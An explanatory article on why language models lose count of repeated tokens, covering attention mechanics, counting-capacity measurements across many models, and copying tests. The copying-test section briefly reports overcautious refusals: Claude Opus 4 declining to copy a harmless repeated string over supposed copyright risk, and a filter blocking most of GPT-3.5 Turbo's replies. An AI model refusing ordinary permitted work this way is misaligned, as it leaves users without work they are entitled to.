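# Why language models lose count of repeated tokens in long contexts

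## How a language model reads a long text

Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots and coding assistants, produce text by predicting one small piece at a time. They can now solve hard mathematics problems this way, but they remain unreliable with long runs of the same item. They miscount the copies, make mistakes when reproducing the run, and overlook a single item that differs from the rest.

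In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked 205 models how many times "a" appeared in a sequence. The sequence came after the question and was that letter repeated, with a comma and a space between copies. A separate instruction told the model to "Return only one integer with no words, punctuation, or explanation". A person could count the copies with tally marks, but the typical model loses the exact count at about 50 copies and the best one at 627.

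Following the row of letters through the network shows why such an easy question could be hard. Nearly all current language models are based on the transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017).

### Tokens, states and layers

Before a model reads a text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens. A token is a word, part of a word or a symbol, which the model processes as one item rather than letter by letter. Every token comes from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The row in the counting prompt alternates between letter tokens and delimiter tokens, so three hundred copies of the letter come to roughly six hundred tokens.

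A model's context is the set of all tokens it can draw on when it produces its next token, and in current models it is very large. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists a context of up to 1,048,576 tokens for an open-weight model that Meta released in October 2026. Three hundred copies of a token take up very little of that, so a model that loses count at that point has not run out of context.

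For each token, the network looks up a vector, a list of numbers. Every copy of "a" gets the same list. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 62 of them in Meta's model, and each layer adds something to it. After any layer, the vector equals the starting vector plus all the updates so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. It has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. "State" here means the residual stream at one position after one layer.

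Each layer makes two updates. First, an attention block, described below, gathers information from other positions. Then an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block transforms each token's vector separately. In the original design, the MLP block multiplies the vector by a matrix to lengthen it, sets the negative entries to zero, multiplies by a second matrix to restore the original length, and adds the result to the stream. Each layer uses the same matrices at every position.

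*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) explains that, in the standard design, MLP blocks process each position independently, attention reads the states at the current and all earlier positions, and components communicate only through the residual stream. Any fact about the row as a whole, including its length, therefore has to pass through attention.

### One attention step

An attention block has several heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies every token's state by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors per token: a query, a key and a value. The head then compares the query at one position with the keys at other positions. If a key matches the query well, its token passes its value to the query's position.

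For the token at position i, with q, k and v for query, key and value and d for the length of the query, the head computes

s(i, j) = q(i) · k(j) / √d

w(i, j) = exp s(i, j) / [exp s(i, 1) + … + exp s(i, i)]

output(i) = w(i, 1) v(1) + … + w(i, i) v(i)

The top line is the dot product, which multiplies the query and key entry by entry and adds up the products, so vectors that point the same way get a high score. The middle line is the softmax, which turns these raw match scores into attention weights between 0 and 1 that sum to 1. An attention weight is the share that one token's state contributes when another token gathers information. The bottom line is a weighted average of the values.

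The sums stop at position i. This restriction, called the causal mask, lets a token gather information only from itself and earlier tokens. Vaswani and colleagues implemented it by setting the scores of later tokens to minus infinity, which the exponential turns into zero. Dai and Fan placed the question above the row, so the states of the letters could already reflect it. If the question had come last, the mask would have kept it from affecting those states.

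Suppose the text is "apple apple pear apple", and the head at the fourth position has learned the query (0, 4, 0, 0), which matches pears. The keys are (1, 0, 0, 0) for "apple" and (0, 1, 0, 0) for "pear". The values are (1, 0) for "apple" and (0, 1) for "pear". Since d is 4, the head divides each dot product by 2.

| Position | Token | Dot product | Score | exp(score) | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
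| 1 | apple | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.096 | (1, 0) |
| 2 | apple | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.096 | (1, 0) |
| 3 | pear | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.711 | (0, 1) |
| 4 | apple | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.096 | (1, 0) |

The exponentials add up to 10.39, and dividing each by that total gives the weights. The output is 0.289 times the apple value plus 0.711 times the pear value, or (0.289, 0.711). A final matrix maps this to the width of the residual stream, and the head adds the result to the state at position 4. The state for that "apple" token now includes the information that a pear came earlier.

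If the query were all zeros, every score would be 0, every weight would be 0.25, and the output would be (0.75, 0.25). The 0.75 is the apples' share of the row, not their number. At position 2, the mask leaves only two apples, so the output is (1, 0) for any query.

Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads per layer, each with queries of 64 numbers. They used several heads partly to make up for the resolution lost by averaging over positions.

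### Where a token stands

This arithmetic does not depend on word order. Swapping the pear with the first apple, for example, does not change the output at position 4. A model therefore needs a positional encoding, a signal that makes attention depend on where tokens are relative to each other.

Vaswani and colleagues used an absolute encoding. They gave each position its own vector, built from sine and cosine waves, and added it to the starting vector of the token at that position. Position vectors that the network learned in training gave nearly the same results.

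*RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021) proposed the rotary encoding, which rotates each query and key, two numbers at a time, through angles that grow with the token's position. It leaves the starting vectors unchanged. The rotations affect the dot product of a query and a key only through the difference between their angles, so position enters the score only as the distance between the two tokens, as *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) shows.

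Rotary encoding is still widespread, though many newer models no longer apply it in every layer. *Shifting Mechanisms* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2026) describes a trend towards hybrids. In one common version, most layers use rotary encoding but attend only to a fixed window of recent tokens, while a minority attend to the whole context and have no positional encoding. Meta's model has this design, with 46 local layers and 16 global ones. In such a global layer, two tokens with the same state get exactly the same score from any query, so their scores can differ only if earlier layers have made their states different. The mask still provides some information about order, because the average at position 500 covers one more token than the average at position 499. In principle, a network can recover positions from that alone.

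### From the last position to an answer

After the last layer, the model has one final state for every token in the prompt, but it uses only the state at the last position to choose the next token. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how a matrix called the unembedding turns that state into one score for each entry in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

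The mask is the reason for choosing the last position. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out that only this position has access to the entire input. The state at the 150th copy of "a" cannot contain information about later copies, so no position before the last can hold the full count.

Immediate answering means that the model gives its answer without writing anything first. In the counting prompt, the last layer's output at the last position must therefore contain the total in a form the unembedding can use. A longer number may take more than one token, but the extra steps only produce the remaining digits and leave no room to write out a tally.

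The last position can get some of its information about the letters indirectly, through the positions in between. In one layer, the state at the hundredth copy can take in information about the copies before it, and in the next layer, later positions can get that information from the hundredth copy. But each further step uses another layer, and the model has the same number of layers for thirty copies as for three thousand. A few models from late 2026 run some of their layers two or three times, but their designers also fix that number in advance. GLM-5.4, in Raschka's list, makes 106 layer applications with 78 distinct layers.

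Reasoning mode, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, loosens this constraint. Each token the model writes joins the context and passes through all the layers, and every later position can attend to it. The written steps thus act as an external memory, and the amount of computation can grow with the difficulty of the question. Among 77 models that Dai and Fan ran both ways, the median one produced 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on. A model told to return a single integer can still write these steps, because the instruction governs only the final reply. Results for the same model can therefore come from two quite different procedures, and a measurement is hard to interpret without knowing whether reasoning was on.

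### Counting, copying and retrieval

Three tasks on long inputs use the mechanisms described above in different ways, so they need to be considered separately, although failures on them are often grouped together as trouble with long context.

In retrieval, the model has to find one fact in the prompt, such as a door code in the middle of a long report. The pear in the example was a case of retrieval, and one head came close to solving it. Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) note in *When Can Transformers Count to n?* that in theory a transformer of fixed size can retrieve a fact from a context of any length, since a single head can pick out a matching token and pass on its content. In practice, models retrieve facts less reliably as texts grow.

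Yehudai and colleagues define counting as finding how many positions hold a given token. In the row a a b b a c c d a, the answer for "a" is 4. Missing any one of the four makes the answer wrong, and no single position contains the total for an attention head to find. They call counting strictly harder than retrieval for this reason. Dai and Fan make a similar point about partial information. A search through half a document may still find the door code, but a count over half of it misses everything in the other half.

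Copying means reproducing each item in order, so at every step the model needs only the next item. With ordinary text, this is roughly a series of retrievals, because the words just written usually show how far through the original the model is. In a row of three hundred identical letters, the letters just written don't show the model's position, so it is hard to know when to stop, even though the next token is easy to predict for nearly the whole row.

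Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, also use "copying" for tasks that count as retrieval under the division above. In these tasks, a model has to report a single token, such as the last digit of a long row of ones that ends in a zero.

An ordinary program does all three without effort. To count, it needs four lines:

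```
total = 0
for item in sequence:
    if item == "a":
        total = total + 1
```

To copy a row of letters, a program keeps an index, writes out the letter at that index, raises the index by one and stops at the end of the row. To retrieve one, it compares each letter with the target and stops at a match. The program stores an exact whole number that it can overwrite, and its loop can run as many times as there are letters. A single pass through a transformer has no such number or loop. It sends all the letters through the same fixed stack of layers side by side.

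The recurrent networks that preceded the transformer read a text one token at a time and computed each state from the one before, a structure suited to keeping a running total. Vaswani and colleagues removed this step-by-step dependence because it made training slow. With attention, the number of steps that must happen in sequence stays constant as the text gets longer, and the hardware can process all positions of a training text at once.

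## How far models can count identical items

Dai and Fan obtained the figures of 50 and 627 copies by giving each model a row of one letter, then two, then three, and so on, with a single question at each length. They turned tools off, asked for the most probable token at every step wherever the provider allowed it, and took the last whole number in the reply as the answer. They gave credit only for the exact total. The 205 models produced 296 measurements because Dai and Fan treated reasoning on and reasoning off as separate configurations of the same model.

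### Finding the boundary

The length of the first wrong answer is a misleading summary of such a scan. In 284 of the 296 measurements, the model gave the exact count again at some greater length. The first error also tends to come earlier when a tester tries more lengths.

Dai and Fan measure a model's counting capacity (CC), the length up to which it gives the exact count more often than not. They fit two accuracy rates to all of the model's right and wrong answers: p₁, above one half, up to some length, and p₂, below one half, beyond it. The CC is the length that best separates the two rates.

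Take a cut after the first k of n lengths, with c₁ right answers before it and c₂ after it. Then p₁ is c₁/k, p₂ is c₂/(n − k), and the log-likelihood of the record is

ℓ(k) = c₁ ln p₁ + (k − c₁) ln(1 − p₁) + c₂ ln p₂ + (n − k − c₂) ln(1 − p₂)

CC is the k that makes this largest. Suppose a model is tested at 20 lengths. It is right from 1 to 12 except at 7, and wrong from 13 to 20 except for a lucky guess at 15. A cut after length 6, just before the first error, scores −9.6. A cut after the lucky guess scores −7.5, and a cut after length 12 scores −6.5, the highest of any cut. A single rate of 12 in 20 for all lengths scores −13.5. Dai and Fan accept that there is a boundary only if the two-rate fit beats the single rate by more than ln n, which is 3.0 here. The margin is 7.0, so the CC is 12.

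Because only exact counts are scored as correct, a model is unlikely to pass by estimating. A model that estimated only the rough length of the row, and picked each time among four likely numbers, would have less than a one in a thousand chance of appearing to count reliably up to 49.

Each scan ran until the fit found a boundary and accuracy beyond it was clearly below one half, or until it reached 3,000 copies. In 256 measurements, wrong answers determined the boundary. In nearly all the others, the model reached its limit of 8,192 output tokens first, so Dai and Fan treat those figures as lower bounds.

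### Results for 205 models

In all 256 of those measurements, the model lost count far below the ceiling. Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, counted the highest, reaching 627 with reasoning on and 580 with it off. Dai and Fan compared 77 models in this way, and the median difference between the two settings was zero.

The table gives the CC of some of the more recent models, with reasoning off where the catalogue lists both settings.

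| Model | Developer | CC |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 618 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | Google | 518 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Google | 352 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 317 |
| Grok 4.6 | xAI | 226 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 208 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Meta | 195 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 179 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 105 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | Alibaba | 70 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 54 |
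| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 41 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 36 |

Newer models sometimes count less far than older ones. Claude Opus fell from 618 in version 4.6 to 158 in version 4.7 and 133 in version 4.8. Its price stayed the same, which Dai and Fan take as evidence against a switch to a smaller model. GPT-5.5 reached half the length that GPT-5.4 did. Larger models tend to count further. Among the 103 models whose size is public, CC correlates with total parameters at 0.69.

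The median CC was 35 for models released in 2023, 27 for 2024, 44 for 2025 and 56 for 2026. Over the same period, the models' median context window grew from 12,288 tokens to a million. The paper's headline comparison, a 1.6-fold rise in counting against a roughly 80-fold rise in context, starts from 2023, which is a weak baseline because that group has only four models. Measured from the 22 models of 2024, the median CC doubled while the context window grew about eightfold, so counting still lags, but by much less.

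Accuracy drops abruptly. Claude Fable 5 answered correctly more than 80% of the time up to about 313 copies, but less than 20% of the time from about 345. In the models that Dai and Fan rescanned five times around the boundary, this drop typically spanned a tenth of the CC, and the widest spanned 43%.

Each figure in the catalogue is approximate. Five scans of Gemini 3.7 Flash that started from short rows gave boundaries of 290, 346, 370, 386 and 394. Dai and Fan therefore don't treat differences of 20 to 30% between two models as meaningful, so Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Fable 5 are tied. Repeat measurements sometimes differ by more. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning off, has a CC of 102 in the catalogue and 60 in a separate set of scans of the same prompt.

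The length at which a model loses count and the wrong answers it gives near that length are distinctive enough to identify the model. Dai and Fan tested a reseller that offered access to Claude, GPT and Grok models. All eight models they scanned under Claude names lost count between 460 and 480 items and made the same errors at the same lengths, although the real Claude models lose count at lengths ranging from 92 to 622. The models sold under GPT and Grok names all behaved like one small OpenAI model. The operator later confirmed that it used a single model for each group.

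The catalogue contains none of the flagship models released in autumn 2026, but a newer study, *Give the Model a Finger* (2026), tested counting in pictures. It put the limit of exact counting at about 150 dots for both Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and both undercounted beyond that. These estimates are uncertain, with ranges of 100 to 200 dots for Flash and 50 to 200 for Pro. GPT-5 mini counted accurately up to 7 dots, compared with 60 letters in the text catalogue.

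Models also used to struggle with short lists of different items. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) asked seven open-weight models to count the items in lists of 3 to 15. On lists of common English words, accuracy ran from 30% for OLMo 2 32B to 86% for Qwen 2.5 72B. Most of these models are from an older generation. *The Position Curse* (2026) found that the more recent Qwen3.5 answered correctly 96% of the time with 4 billion parameters and 100% with 9 billion, on lists of up to 20 items. Dai and Fan put the CC of the 9-billion-parameter model at 35, so it starts to miscount at lengths not far beyond those in that test.

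### What the wrong answers look like

Wrong counts are far from random, and researchers noticed a liking for round numbers as early as 2024. Barbero, Banino and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5, then one of Google's leading models, on four tasks:

- adding up 1 + 1 + … + 1
- counting the ones in a row of ones
- counting the ones in a random row in which about 70% of the digits were ones
- counting how often the word "car" appeared in a sentence

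Barbero and colleagues tried each task with an instruction to give only the answer, with an instruction to break the problem down, and with worked examples that split the row into groups of five. Accuracy fell quickly as the rows got longer. The most common answer by far was 100, so errors in the first two tasks were relatively small when the true total was near 100. This pattern disappeared in the third task, where a row of 100 digits held only about 70 ones. The researchers suggested that the model was using a crude form of subitising, the ability to recognise the number of objects in a small group at a glance, instead of counting.

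A rough impression of size can't fully explain how current models count, because it would not give exact totals at nearly every length up to 300 and then fail within a few dozen more. Past that point, however, the models do seem to go back to estimating. Dai and Fan found two patterns in the wrong answers. Some are off by a constant amount, so they form lines parallel to the line of correct answers when plotted against the true counts. Most of these errors are between one and five, but beyond about a hundred copies there are also clusters at 100 too many, 100 too few and 50 too few, which differ between developers. Other answers, which look like guesses, are off by more than ten and fall on the same round values whatever the true count is.

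The errors of exactly 100 are the odder of the two, because the last two digits of the count are still right. A model may write a number such as 297 in several tokens, so one possible explanation is that it has the right total but gets the first digit wrong when writing it. To test this, Dai and Fan repeated the scan, asking for the answer in English words, as four digits separated by spaces, and as the last digit alone. Seven of the nine configurations they tried followed these formats. With words, the CC was 0.80 to 1.28 times its usual value, with a median of 1.00, so the answer format does not set the boundary.

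Of the seven models, only Gemini 3.7 Flash makes errors of a hundred. Past its boundary, its answer was exactly 100 too low in 32 of 47 errors with ordinary numerals, 31 of 62 with words and 42 of 58 with spaced digits. For 297 copies, it might write "one hundred ninety-seven". When asked for only the last digit, it was right in 233 of 240 trials, at lengths up to 479. It is unclear how the model keeps the units while dropping a hundred.

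This means the error did not come from writing the final answer. It could still have come from a slip in the reasoning, since Gemini 3.7 Flash wrote a median of 1,800 tokens before each answer. None of the models that answered immediately counted far enough to make errors of a hundred, but one of them, Gemma 4 26B, made a similar, smaller error. Its most common wrong answer was ten too low, both in numerals and in words.

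Models make other kinds of errors on shorter lists. Ait Hou and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5 32B was always right on lists of 10 items but right only 5% of the time on lists of 11, because it tended to change odd totals to a nearby even number. Gemma 2 27B did the same. Given identical prompts, Llama 3.1 70B answered too low in 99% of its errors on common words, and OLMo 2 32B repeatedly gave a few mid-range answers such as 8, 9 and 11. A general loss of resolution in attention cannot by itself explain why 12 items would be easier to count than 11, since it would make accuracy decline steadily with length. Something the particular model has learned must also contribute.

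### Changing the symbol or the delimiter

Unlike a program that counts letters, a language model counts some letters better than others. How far it can count can also depend on what separates the letters. Claude Sonnet 5 counted the letter "a" to 89 with commas between the copies, but only to 19 with section signs (§).

Dai and Fan tested 16 models on 11 encodings to find out how much the choice of item and separator matters. Eight encodings kept the comma as the separator and varied the item, using Latin letters, a double "aa", Greek letters and Chinese characters. The other three kept the letter "a" as the item and separated the copies with a space, a vertical bar or a section sign. Dai and Fan then split the variation in the logarithm of CC into three parts. On a logarithmic scale, halving CC counts the same for a strong model as for a weak one.

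The choice of model accounts for 77% of the variation in CC, and the encoding for 6%. The remaining 18% (the figures are rounded) combines random differences between scans with encoding effects that differ between models. Models also rank in roughly the same order under each encoding. CC therefore depends mainly on the model, at least when models differ as widely as these, whose typical capacities range from 12 to 295. Among six open-weight models with capacities within a factor of three of each other, the model accounts for only 39% of the variation and the encoding for 30%.

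The 6% is an average effect, and it hides some very large individual ones:

| Model | a with commas | a with spaces | a with section signs | aa with commas | Greek α with commas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 370 | 141 | 42 | 428 | 96 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 351 | 217 | 349 | 293 | 289 |
| GPT-5.4 | 189 | 125 | 31 | 171 | 177 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 55 | 50 | 18 | 5 | 59 |

The section sign cut the capacity of five of the 16 models to a third or less and left three almost unchanged. Changing the text around the question had no such effect. When Dai and Fan placed 5,000 to 20,000 tokens of neutral instructions before the question, every answer they checked stayed the same. They have not found a prompt that gives a higher capacity than the bare question does.

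The counting limit falls from 370 to 42 when section signs replace commas as the delimiter. Attention has the same number of copies to average over in either case, so averaging alone should not cause this drop. At least part of the limit must come from how each model has learned to handle particular strings.

### Merged tokens

One popular explanation for counting errors is tokenization. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which builds the vocabulary by merging pieces of text that often occur together. A chatbot asked for the number of r's in "strawberry" may receive the word as two or three tokens, none of which is the letter r. It can then determine how many r's a token contains only if it learned this from its training data.

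In *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, Zhang, Cao and You (2024) tested how tokenization affects counting, though they had no access to the tokenizers. They generated 1,000 random strings of a's and b's for each range of lengths and asked models to count one of the letters. They changed the punctuation to control how the tokenizer split each string. Without separators, the tokenizer merges two to four letters into one token. Spaces or commas put each letter in a different token, which may also include the separator. Quotation marks around each letter give it its own token.

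The next table shows the percentage of correct answers GPT-4o mini gave when counting the letter "a". The columns marked "steps" show results for prompts that included an instruction to write out a running count while going through the string.

| Format | 10–20 letters, immediate | 10–20 letters, steps | 30–40 letters, immediate | 30–40 letters, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aba | 30 | 46 | 6 | 2 |
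| a b a | 46 | 58 | 8 | 11 |
| a, b, a | 56 | 55 | 10 | 28 |
| "a", "b", "a" | 51 | 97 | 8 | 56 |

With written steps, giving each letter its own token raised accuracy on the longer strings from 2% to 56%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best with commas, rising from 51% to 91% on strings of the same length. The direction of the errors also fits the explanation. When letters were merged into tokens, all of GPT-4o mini's wrong answers on the longer strings were too low, as expected if it left out some of the letters inside a token such as "abaa".

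The columns for immediate answers are evidence against tokenization as the main cause. With 30 to 40 letters, GPT-4o mini scored no higher than 10% in any format, while Zhang and colleagues estimate that random guessing would score 3 to 4%. Even when each letter had its own token, the model could not count them in one pass.

Dai and Fan separated the copies with commas in their prompt and checked token counts across the tokenizers for signs of merging, but their models still lost count. In the panel of 16 models, the number of tokens per item explains about 1% of the variation in CC between encodings of the same model. For the six open-weight models, it explains 20%. Using a space as the delimiter halves the number of tokens per item in these six models, and it lowered the CC of all of them. This is the kind of effect Zhang and colleagues describe, but it only changes how far the models can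 count before they fail.

*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) examined five small models that miscounted repeated words and concluded that tokenization accounted for none of the failure. Ait Hou and colleagues found that all seven of their models did better on lists of random strings than on lists of common words, by 7 to 24 percentage points, even though the strings took about four times as many tokens per item. Random strings are also easier to tell apart, so extra tokens may still do some harm, but the result shows that splitting items into more pieces need not make counting harder.

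Tokenization therefore explains much of why models miscount letters inside words and runs with no separator, but little of why they lose count of clearly separated items at 50 or 600.

Zhang and colleagues also found that rare letters were easier to count. In strings that mixed four different letters, with 80 to 100 letters in total, GPT-4o mini counted z correctly 62% of the time and e 52% of the time. They suggest that the vector for a common letter carries more unrelated information, which distracts the model's attention. Dai and Fan's scans of identical letters don't show this pattern. GPT-4.1 could count up to 101 b's but only 55 a's, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better with a, reaching 370 compared with 292 for b.

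### What is being counted

If the letter matters, the meaning of the items might matter too. Ríos-García, Alampara and Jablonka (2026) tested this in *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* with WhatCounts, a test in which models count the items in a list. Each list contains one of six kinds of item: street addresses, chemical names, cities, people's names, phone numbers, or symbols such as emojis. The items are separated by vertical bars, with no duplicates, and the lists range from fewer than ten items to about 650.

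The gap in accuracy between the kind of item a model counted best and the kind it counted worst was 41 percentage points for OpenAI's o3, 24 for Claude Sonnet 4, 14 for DeepSeek-V3 and 6 for Kimi K2. The headline figure of more than 40% comes from o3 alone. With 80 questions per kind, chance alone could produce a gap of about 10 points between the best and worst of six equally hard kinds, so the two smaller gaps may reflect little more than chance. The two larger gaps are well above that level.

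Item length does not fully explain the gap between kinds of item. A chemical name took 41 tokens on average and a city about 3, but when Ríos-García and colleagues made new lists with equal numbers of tokens for every kind, the gap stayed above 25 points in all four models. Naming the separator in the question made almost no difference to o3 or Claude, and neither did wrapping every item in a pair of tags to mark its boundaries. Three of the four models did better at copying the list and adding the tags than at counting, so they could tell the items apart even though they got the total wrong. More than half of every model's wrong answers were multiples of ten.

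The items in these lists all differ, so models also lose count without any repetition. Dai and Fan also found that when the target was scattered among other items, six open-weight models gave the right total only 10 to 48% of the time, at counts they handled reliably in a row of identical letters.

Training unrelated to counting can change which kinds of items a model has trouble counting. Ríos-García and colleagues compared architecturally identical versions of Tulu 2 13B, an older open model, that other researchers had trained further on 60,000 examples of which chatbot replies people prefer. With one dataset, accuracy rose from 20% to 30% on phone numbers and fell from 16% to 9% on addresses, while overall accuracy barely changed. Other datasets changed accuracy on other kinds of items. Two training methods applied to the same data gave similar overall accuracy, so the choice of data seems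 to matter more than the method.

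## Copying repetitive text and spotting the one different word

A model that miscounts a row of repeated words might still represent the row correctly and fail only at producing the total. Asking it to copy the row tests this, because copying doesn't require a total. Changing one word in the row makes the test stricter, because an accurate copy must have that word in the right place.

### The repeated-words test

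Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) describes a large test of this kind on models such as GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3. The prompt was "Simply replicate the following text, output the exact same text", followed by one word repeated many times with a single different word somewhere in the row. The rows had 12 lengths, from 25 to 10,000 words. The different word appeared at every position in rows of up to 100 words, and at roughly a hundred evenly spaced positions in longer rows. This gave 1,090 variations for each pair of words.

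Three of the seven word pairs differed by one letter or a capital: "apples" among copies of "apple", "apple" among copies of "apples", and "Golden" among copies of "golden". Two had a clearly different word, "run" or "San Francisco", among copies of "orange". The last two were "sf" among copies of "San Francisco" and "Golden Gate Park" among copies of "Golden Gate Bridge", with each name treated as one word.

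Chroma turned reasoning off or set it to the lowest level a model allowed, which was 128 tokens for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model could write up to twice as many tokens as it had received, unless its output limit was lower.

The score was based on the normalized Levenshtein distance. The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. The usual way to normalize it is to divide by the length of the longer text. Subtracting the result from 1 gives a score of 1 for a perfect copy. Suppose the original is "apple apple apples apple", which has 24 characters:

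| Copy | Edits | Longer text | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| apple apple apple apple | 1 | 24 | 0.96 |
| apple apple apples | 6 | 24 | 0.75 |
| apple apple apples apple apple apple apple apple | 24 | 48 | 0.50 |

On long rows, the odd word barely affects this score. A copy of a 1,000-word row that changes the one "apples" to "apple" has one wrong character in 6,000 and scores 0.9998. The score mainly depends on whether the copy has the right length and contains no unrelated text. Chroma therefore checked separately whether the odd word appeared and whether it was in the right position.

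### Overruns, stray text and refusals

Scores fell as the text got longer in all four model families (Claude, GPT, Gemini and Qwen). Among the Claude models, Opus 4 declined the most slowly, but Sonnet 3.5 scored higher than the newer ones up to its output limit of 8,192 tokens.

As rows got longer, models often failed by repeating the common word until they hit the output limit. GPT-4 Turbo did this on rows of 50 to 250 words, came close to the right length at 500 words, and stopped too early beyond that. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote too few words even on rows of 50.

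Other copies turned into text that was not in the prompt. In the Gemini models, this typically began at 500 to 750 words. On one 10,000-word row of "orange", Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the word three times and then produced what looks like the web address of a news story about sheriff's deputies in Orange County. Qwen3-8B produced stray text from about 5,000 words. When copying a row of "golden", it began repeating sentences about needing a break and perhaps going to the beach. GPT-4.1 mini made smaller slips, such as "Gate Gate" in the rows of bridge names. These slips came after the odd word, and Chroma noticed that the odd word's position correlated with where the stray words began.

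Claude Opus 4 did not attempt the copy in 2.89% of cases, GPT-4.1 in 2.55% and Qwen3-8B in 4.21%. A content filter blocked 60.29% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies, so Chroma dropped that model. Opus 4 sometimes refused because the text seemed to contain an error, which means it had found the odd word. In another refusal, it cited the risk of reproducing copyrighted material, though the text only repeated "San Francisco". It then correctly described a 25-word row, with "sf" first and 24 copies after it. A refusal like this comes from how developers trained the model and is weak evidence about the limits of attention.

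Chroma left refusals and other non-attempts out of the scores. GPT-4.1's refusals typically began around 2,500 words. If all of them came at that length or above, they would make up about 7% of its prompts there, so the published scores for long rows are somewhat higher than they would be if refusals counted as failures. Chroma also excluded some Gemini 2.5 Pro replies containing only dashes and line breaks, and gives no rate for those.

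Chroma sells retrieval software, which picks out relevant passages to shorten a model's input. It has a commercial interest in showing that long inputs harm performance, but it published the code needed to repeat its tests.

A more important problem in interpreting the result is that the output grows with the input. In Chroma's needle-in-a-haystack experiments, the answer stays short however long the text is, but here a longer row gives the model more to read and more to write. The score is a proportion, so isolated slips at a constant rate would not lower it as the row gets longer. The decline must come from errors that become more frequent with length or that continue once they start, such as failing to stop. The test cannot show whether the errors come from reading or writing, and Chroma does not propose a mechanism.

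The same problem affects the result for position. Claude and GPT models placed the odd word most accurately when it came near the start of the row, especially in long rows. Late placement would be harder even for a model that read every position equally well, because the model must first write the exact number of common words that come before the odd one. That number is four for an odd word in position 5 and 4,999 for one in position 5,000, so the result doesn't show that the models read early words better.

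### One digit at the end of a row

A test with a one-digit answer removes the effect of long outputs. Barbero and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 a row of ones ending in a single zero and asked for the last digit. They also gave it a row of ones starting with a single zero and asked for the first digit. In both versions, the right answer was always 0 and only the number of ones changed.

Gemini found the first digit much more easily than the last. At about 300 digits, it began to answer 1 when asked for the last digit, which was 0. The model did not have to write any copies before giving the zero, so the advantage of the early position must come from how the network processes the row. Barbero and colleagues attribute it to the larger number of paths from early tokens to the final state.

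The original prompt put the question after the row. Barbero and colleagues also tried two prompts with the question first, so that the states of the digits can reflect what the model has to find. The wording affected accuracy, but Gemini eventually failed with both.

Accuracy also improved when the prompt hinted that the answer was "not necessarily a 1" and told the model to check carefully, and, separately, when alternating ones and zeros replaced the unbroken run of ones. Barbero and colleagues take both results as support for their view that the growing mass of ones drowns out the zero. Neither result is decisive, because each change could favor the answer 0 for another reason. With only two digits in the row, a hint against 1 practically gives the answer away. Zeros throughout the row could also lead a model to answer 0 even if it has lost information about the last digit.

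### Copying tests on models from 2026

Gemini 1.5 is old, and the models Chroma tested date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models still make mistakes on repetitive text, and two studies from 2026 used comparisons that separate the effect of repetition from the effect of length.

*Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5 could copy strings of 30 to 3,000 letters. Some strings were random, some were made of blocks of one repeated letter, averaging about 100 letters per block, and some were a single letter throughout. Each length and type had 50 trials, and only a perfect copy counted as correct. The models copied even long random strings almost flawlessly but often failed on repetitive strings of the same length, so output length alone does not explain the errors.

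In three of its attempts to copy a row of 300 identical letters, Qwen3.5 ran on too long once, stopped early once, and returned nothing once. Across the whole test, it returned nothing for 69 of the 250 single-letter strings and 43 of the 250 block strings, but it always returned something for the random strings.

These strings had no separators, so the tokenizer merged letters. One OpenAI tokenizer turns 300 b's into 75 copies of a four-letter token. But merging cannot be the whole explanation, because *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar errors with symbols that each took exactly one token.

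Wen and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus in June 2026. One task resembled the odd-word test, but with many odd items instead of one. Each string was a random mix of about 95% a's and 5% b's, 128 to about 4,000 symbols long. In another task, closer to everyday work, the models had to turn a list of 200 to 500 measurements into a Python list. The measurements repeated in a cycle of 2 to 10 values. All five models made mistakes on a substantial share of the inputs, and accuracy dropped further with length, often to well below 50%.

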